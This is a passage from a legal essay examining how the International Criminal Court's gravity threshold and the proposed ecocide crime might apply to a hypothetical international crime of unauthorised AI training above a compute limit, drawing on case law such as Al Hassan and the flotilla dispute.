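In September 2024 Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed adding ecocide to the Statute as a fifth crime. They used a definition that an expert panel wrote in 2021 for the Stop Ecocide Foundation, a campaign group. It covers unlawful or wanton acts by someone who knows of a "substantial likelihood" that the acts will cause environmental damage that is severe and either widespread or long-term.

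Under the draft Elements of ecocide, which the Assembly of States Parties circulated in 2024, the crime does not require actual damage, only acts that were substantially likely to cause it. An executive who knowingly approved a dam so weak that it would probably collapse and poison a river basin could be guilty even if the dam held. According to the commentary on the draft, the panel replaced the Statute's usual mental element, which requires near certainty, because people can seldom predict environmental damage that confidently.

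The panel defined its qualifiers with other open-ended terms. Damage is severe if it involves "very serious" harm to any element of the environment, and long-term if nature cannot repair it "within a reasonable period of time". It is widespread if it extends beyond a "limited geographic area", crosses a state border, or affects an entire ecosystem, an entire species or a large number of people. In 1976, the negotiators of a convention against manipulating the environment as a weapon were more exact. They recorded that "widespread" meant several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" meant a period of months, or about a season.

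In *Should Ecocide Be Added to the Rome Statute?*, Killean cautiously supports the new crime but thinks the panel's general formula leaves too much to the interpretation of prosecutors and judges, who have few clear prohibitions on environmental harm in international law to guide them. Killean would add a list of examples and keep a residual category for new kinds of harm, as in the definition of crimes against humanity.

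Other objections concern the word "wanton", which the panel defined as reckless disregard for damage that would be "clearly excessive" in relation to the expected social and economic benefits. Some critics dislike the idea that benefits to people could ever excuse such damage. Killean would drop "clearly" and consider banning some harms, such as the extinction of a species, whatever the benefit. Killean also cites two practical defences of the definition. Christina Voigt, a panel member, argued that states would be less likely to adopt a purely environmental test, and Darryl Robinson argued that without some balancing the crime would cover too much ordinary human activity.

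The balancing test would work badly for AI. If an executive sincerely expects a model to cure cancer, few risks look clearly excessive compared with the anticipated benefits. But the ecocide definition also covers unlawful acts, which it does not require courts to weigh against their benefits. An AI version could punish someone who trained a model without the required authorisation while knowing of a substantial likelihood that it would cause severe and widespread harm. The prosecution would still have to prove that likelihood, which is difficult.

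States have not adopted the ecocide amendment. The Democratic Republic of the Congo announced its support in October 2024, but the working group that considers amendments spent much of 2025 on aggression, according to *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court* in The Brussels Times. The article judged it too early to expect a two-thirds majority. The Assembly of States Parties decided to postpone even the aggression proposal to a special session in 2029. *Criminalising Catastrophe* (Mehta, 2026) still described ecocide as a proposal on 3 November 2026. It also discussed a newer plan to add environmental destruction to a separate treaty on crimes against humanity that states are preparing to negotiate.

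National lawmaking has moved faster. Belgium's ecocide law took effect on 1 September 2026, and Croatia's government approved a bill two weeks later, according to Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News*. Several countries might likewise adopt an AI crime before the Assembly seriously considers one.

### The Court's decisions on gravity

In February 2006 Luis Moreno-Ocampo, the Court's first prosecutor, decided not to seek an investigation of British forces in Iraq. He had found a reasonable basis to believe there were four to twelve victims of wilful killing and a small number of victims of inhuman treatment, fewer than 20 people in all. He contrasted these numbers with the thousands of killings his office was investigating in the Congo, northern Uganda and Darfur.

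The comparison was not very consistent. The day after he announced the decision, judges issued a warrant for Thomas Lubanga that covered only the recruitment and use of child soldiers, and no killings. A later prosecutor reopened the examination of British conduct in 2014. She closed it in 2020 because she could not conclude that the British authorities had been unwilling to investigate or prosecute genuinely, not because the alleged crimes were too minor.

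The judges who issued Lubanga's warrant also set out the Court's first test of gravity. They required systematic or large-scale conduct, and gave weight to the "social alarm" it had caused in the international community. They also required the suspect to be among the most senior leaders responsible. They refused a warrant for Bosco Ntaganda under this test because they considered him too junior.

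The appeals judges rejected the test that July. They thought that social alarm depended on how people reacted rather than how serious a crime was, and that limiting the Court to the most senior leaders could "severely hamper" its deterrent role, as Völkerrechtsblog recounts. Their ruling remained confidential until September 2008. The original test would have excluded the case against Ntaganda, but the Court issued the warrant, convicted him on 18 counts and sentenced him to 30 years in prison.

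The appeals judges did not agree on a replacement. In a separate opinion, Judge Georghios Pikis suggested excluding only cases that were insignificant in themselves, where the conduct met the definition of a crime but was peripheral to what the law was meant to prevent. A medical research team that slightly exceeded a training limit would fit this description well.

Judges later had to decide how much a small death toll mattered. In September 2007 rebels attacked an African Union peacekeeping base at Haskanita, in Darfur, killing twelve peacekeepers and seriously wounding eight. The prosecutor charged Bahr Idriss Abu Garda, a rebel commander. In February 2010 pre-trial judges found the case grave enough, partly because the peacekeepers suspended and reduced their work after the attack, leaving civilians who depended on them with less protection. But the judges refused to send Abu Garda to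 trial because the evidence did not sufficiently connect him to the attack.

Three months after that decision, Israeli forces boarded a flotilla carrying aid to Gaza. Ten people died as a result and about 50 others were injured, nearly all on the *Mavi Marmara*. The ship was registered in Comoros, a member state, which referred the incident to the Court in 2013. The following year the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, found a reasonable basis to believe that Israeli soldiers had committed war crimes, but declined to investigate because she thought the potential cases were not grave enough.

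In July 2015, pre-trial judges asked the prosecutor, by two votes to one, to reconsider her refusal, pointing out that there were more casualties than in the case against Abu Garda. She confirmed her refusal in 2017, and again in December 2019 after the appeals judges had ordered her to reconsider properly. In September 2020 the pre-trial judges criticised her reasoning once more but did not ask for another review. By then, the prosecutor and the judges had disagreed for more than five years about whether the same incident, with ten deaths, was grave enough.

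The International Criminal Court clarified the rule in *The Prosecutor v. Al Hassan Ag Abdoul Aziz Ag Mohamed Ag Mahmoud* (2020). Al Hassan worked for the Islamic Police in Timbuktu in 2012, during the same occupation in which Al Mahdi helped destroy the mausoleums. The charges included torture, rape and forced marriage. Al Hassan's lawyers called him a minor police administrator and argued that the case involved too few incidents and too few identified victims.

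All five appeals judges rejected this argument. They held that Article 17(1)(d) excludes only "rather unusual cases" in which conduct technically meets the definition of a crime but is of "marginal gravity". Judges must consider quantitative and qualitative factors together, and the number of victims is not decisive. The rule does not require the Court to choose only the worst cases. Gravity concerns only whether the Court should exercise the jurisdiction it has, so a finding of insufficient gravity does not mean that it had no jurisdiction.

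The judges relied on the fact that states had carefully selected crimes that are normally very serious. They also recalled that the idea of a gravity rule arose in the early 1990s, when the International Law Commission was considering a court with jurisdiction over a wider range of treaty crimes. The Commission worried that frequent offences with very broad treaty definitions might overwhelm such a court with minor cases. An AI crime based on a training limit could easily become such an offence.

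Al Hassan had also argued that the judges should ignore the wider attack on the people of Timbuktu when they assessed the gravity of his case. The International Criminal Court disagreed, because an attack on civilians is part of the definition of a crime against humanity. If states made dangerous AI development a crime against humanity and kept that requirement, the attack would account for much of the gravity. A separate crime of exceeding a compute limit would not require an attack, so the prosecutor would have to show that the training run itself was grave enough.

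### Scale, nature, manner and impact

The prosecutor's office assesses gravity by four factors. Scale covers the number of victims, the extent of the damage, and how far it spread in time and space. Nature is the kind of crime, such as murder or the destruction of property. The manner of commission includes planning, cruelty, abuse of power, and how far the accused took part. Impact covers the suffering of victims, their greater vulnerability afterwards, and the social, economic, and environmental damage to their communities.

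The office set out these factors in a 2016 policy on selecting cases, which also allows it to apply a stricter standard than Article 17 when choosing between cases. It therefore turns down many cases that judges would have to accept. CADE's *ICC Office of the Prosecutor invites public input on draft policy* reports that the office's draft policy on cyber-enabled crimes, published in March 2025, used the same factors. According to ASIL, the final version followed on 3 December 2025 and lists "gravity, impact and practicality" among the office's guiding principles.

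The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's draft *Policy on Cyber Enabled Crimes* (2025) discusses crimes that require no harm. Direct and public incitement to genocide is a crime even if no genocide follows, and the war crime of directing an attack against civilians is complete when the attack begins, whether or not it hits anyone. If genocide does follow from incitement, the office counts that towards gravity. The absence of harm therefore makes a case less grave, but does not automatically make it too minor for the Court.

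These comparisons only partly support the case for an AI crime. People who incite genocide want others to commit it, and a commander who directs an attack at civilians intends to attack them. Most AI developers have no comparable aim, so a court could not treat their purpose as making up for the absence of victims.

### Three training runs

Suppose the Statute prohibits training a model above 10²⁵ FLOP without authorisation, and knowingly creating a model that can guide an untrained person through making a deadly pathogen. Three companies train models, none of which has harmed anyone. The first uses 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP because a software error led it to miscount. The second secretly uses 10²⁷. The third uses only 10²³, but its model turns out to have the prohibited ability.

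| Factor | 5% over, by miscounting | 100 times over, concealed | Small run, dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Slight excess | Enormous project | Small project |
| Nature | Breach of a safety rule | Breach of a safety rule, perhaps to build superintelligence | Creation of a dangerous tool |
| Manner | Careless | Planned and hidden | Depends on what the developer knew and did next |
| Impact | None | Risk only | Risk only, but much greater if the developer releases the model |
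| Likely result under Article 17 | Inadmissible | Probably admissible | Uncertain |

The miscounted run should not reach the gravity stage, because its developer, like Anna in the earlier example, would lack the necessary knowledge. If the chief executive had noticed the overrun and let the last few days of training continue, gravity would matter, but the judges should still dismiss the case. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, using 5% more compute gives a developer only the advantage it would have gained anyway from 26 days of improvement in methods. The breach is peripheral to the purpose of the ban, in Pikis's sense, although a national regulator might reasonably impose a fine.

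The manner of commission is the prosecutor's strongest point in the case of the concealed run. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, 100,000 H100 chips would need about 340 days to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. Using that many chips for that long would have to be deliberate, and hiding them would probably involve false records and the cooperation of many employees. Under *Al Hassan*, judges can give such facts considerable weight.

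The defence would answer that planning and secrecy make a harmful act worse but cannot replace the harm. It could add that the Court's cases have involved human suffering or physical destruction. Nobody died in the *Al Mahdi* case, but mausoleums were destroyed and the people of Timbuktu lost places of worship. The Court sentenced Al Mahdi to nine years in prison but noted that crimes against property are generally less grave than crimes against people.

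The prosecutor has the better argument, because *Al Hassan* excludes only marginal cases. If states made it an international crime to exceed a training limit, a secret run at a hundred times that limit would be a central example of the conduct they meant to prevent. If such a run were not grave enough under Article 17, the crime could almost never be prosecuted until someone had been hurt.

The small run shows that a gravity threshold can only exclude cases, not add them. If the Statute contained only the compute limit, the third developer would have committed no crime, and the prosecutor could not rely on the model's danger to bring a charge anyway. Under the ban on the pathogen ability, the developer might be guilty of continuing to train the model after discovering what it could do.

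Gravity would then depend mostly on what the developer did next. A developer who stopped, secured the model and told the authorities would have a good argument that the case was of marginal gravity. One who published the parameters online would not, because nobody could recall the copies that others made. Judges could probably consider these later events, since the International Criminal Court held in *Al Hassan* that the scope of an incident depends on all the circumstances of the case. But if the crime were complete before publication, the defence would object that the prosecutor was relying on conduct that the Statute did not forbid to make the case graver. Drafters could avoid this dispute by making publication a separate offence.

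### Can probability times harm stand in for impact?

Supporters of an AI crime could argue that risk is itself a kind of impact. If a training run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive, its expected death toll is

(1/1,000) × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000.

Prohibited AI development may kill nobody, but it seems odd to treat it as less serious than an attack that kills twelve. The Abu Garda decision offers some support for this view, because the judges counted the loss of protection for civilians in Darfur as part of the impact of an attack on peacekeepers. Civilians with fewer peacekeepers nearby are in greater danger, even if nobody later attacks them.

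However, the formula makes almost every violation grave. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction has an expected death toll of eight, close to the ten deaths in the flotilla case. Suppose that a run at the legal limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, which regulators have accepted, and that the risk rises in proportion to compute. Exceeding the limit by 5% then adds a risk of one in 20 million, or 400 expected deaths. On this measure, the miscounted run is 40 times as grave as the flotilla incident and should be prosecuted in The Hague, even though it is the kind of case a gravity test should screen out.

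The estimates are also too uncertain. If one expert puts the chance of extinction from a model at 10% and another at one in 100 million, the expected death toll is either 800 million or 80. Nuclear regulators can use small probabilities, such as a target of no more than one severe core accident in 10,000 years of operating a reactor, because engineers can estimate accident rates from long records of how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has similar records for superintelligence. Judges who had to settle gravity before the trial would have to choose between experts without hearing the full evidence.

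The ecocide proposal requires both a substantial likelihood and severe damage, rather than multiplying probability by severity. This excludes remote catastrophes, but for AI it may exclude too much. A 5% chance of human extinction would mean 400 million expected deaths, yet a defence lawyer could plausibly argue that 5% is not a substantial likelihood.

Drafters could instead lower the required probability as the threatened harm grows, but never below a fixed minimum. For example, they might require a 20% chance of an event that would kill a thousand people but only a 1% chance of one that would kill a million or more. These numbers are invented, and states would have to decide which risks they were prepared to punish. The minimum matters most, because without it a prosecutor could offset any tiny probability by alleging a larger disaster.

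Judges would assess gravity better by looking at concrete facts about the risk than by calculating an expected death toll. They could ask whether the model had shown a dangerous ability in tests, whether it had internet access, whether anyone could have shut it down, and how close it came to causing harm. The company's own forecasts would also be relevant. If its safety staff had estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe and an executive secretly continued development, the court could treat that decision as very serious without determining whether the estimate was correct.

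Companies would again have a reason not to investigate the danger. One possible answer comes from the commentary on the ecocide proposal, which interprets reckless disregard as covering people so indifferent to their duties that they failed to consider the danger at all. An AI crime could likewise cover an executive who refused to commission a required risk assessment.

### Can gravity make up for a broad definition?

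Any simple ban on training above a compute limit will cover some harmless projects. Its supporters might defend the breadth as follows:

1. A definition that covered only dangerous models would be too vague or too hard to prove.
2. A compute limit is clear, but it also covers some harmless models.
3. Article 17(1)(d) prevents the Court from trying cases of marginal gravity.
4. The Court would therefore not try anyone for training a harmless model.
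5. The breadth of the definition would therefore do no injustice.

The weakness of this argument is that, under complementarity, most prosecutions would take place in national courts, which do not have to apply Article 17. A state that copied the international definition into its own law without adding a gravity rule could imprison the leader of the medical research team. An overbroad definition can also do damage without any trial, because cautious researchers may abandon useful work that a narrower one would permit.

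The fourth step also relies too heavily on a rule meant for unusual cases. In *Al Hassan*, the judges could treat marginal gravity as rare because the crimes in the Statute are normally grave. If most violations of a compute limit were harmless, most cases would be marginal. Judges would then, in practice, decide which AI projects were criminal, a decision states are supposed to make when they define the crime.

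Opponents of a broad definition can also reply that a gravity filter applied after the act gives nobody fair warning. The flotilla dispute shows how hard it is for lawyers to predict the filter's results. A ruling on gravity may also come late. Mali surrendered Al Hassan to the Court on 31 March 2018, and the appeals judges settled the gravity question on 19 February 2020, almost 23 months later. A developer who won on this ground could spend a similar period in custody first.

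This reply rules out a vague definition such as "dangerous AI development". The definition itself must meet the certainty requirement, and a later ruling on whether the Court should hear a case cannot make a vague definition certain.

The reply is less successful against a clear definition, because a law can be broad without being vague. A developer who knowingly uses 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the limit is 10²⁵ has had precise notice that this is a crime. If judges later dismiss the case as marginal, they treat the developer more leniently than the text of the law indicated, and people do not need advance notice of lenient treatment. Critics can still object that the law punishes harmless conduct and gives prosecutors too much discretion, but they cannot claim that the developer had no way to know what it prohibited.

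A gravity threshold can therefore exclude a few trivial cases at the edge of a clearly defined crime, but it cannot define the crime itself. States could rely on it less by writing a wide margin into the definition. For example, national law could punish unauthorised training above 10²⁵ FLOP, while the international crime began at 10²⁶ FLOP and also required deliberate concealment from the authorities. The company that exceeded 10²⁵ by 5% would then fall outside the international definition, and its lawyers could tell it so before training began.
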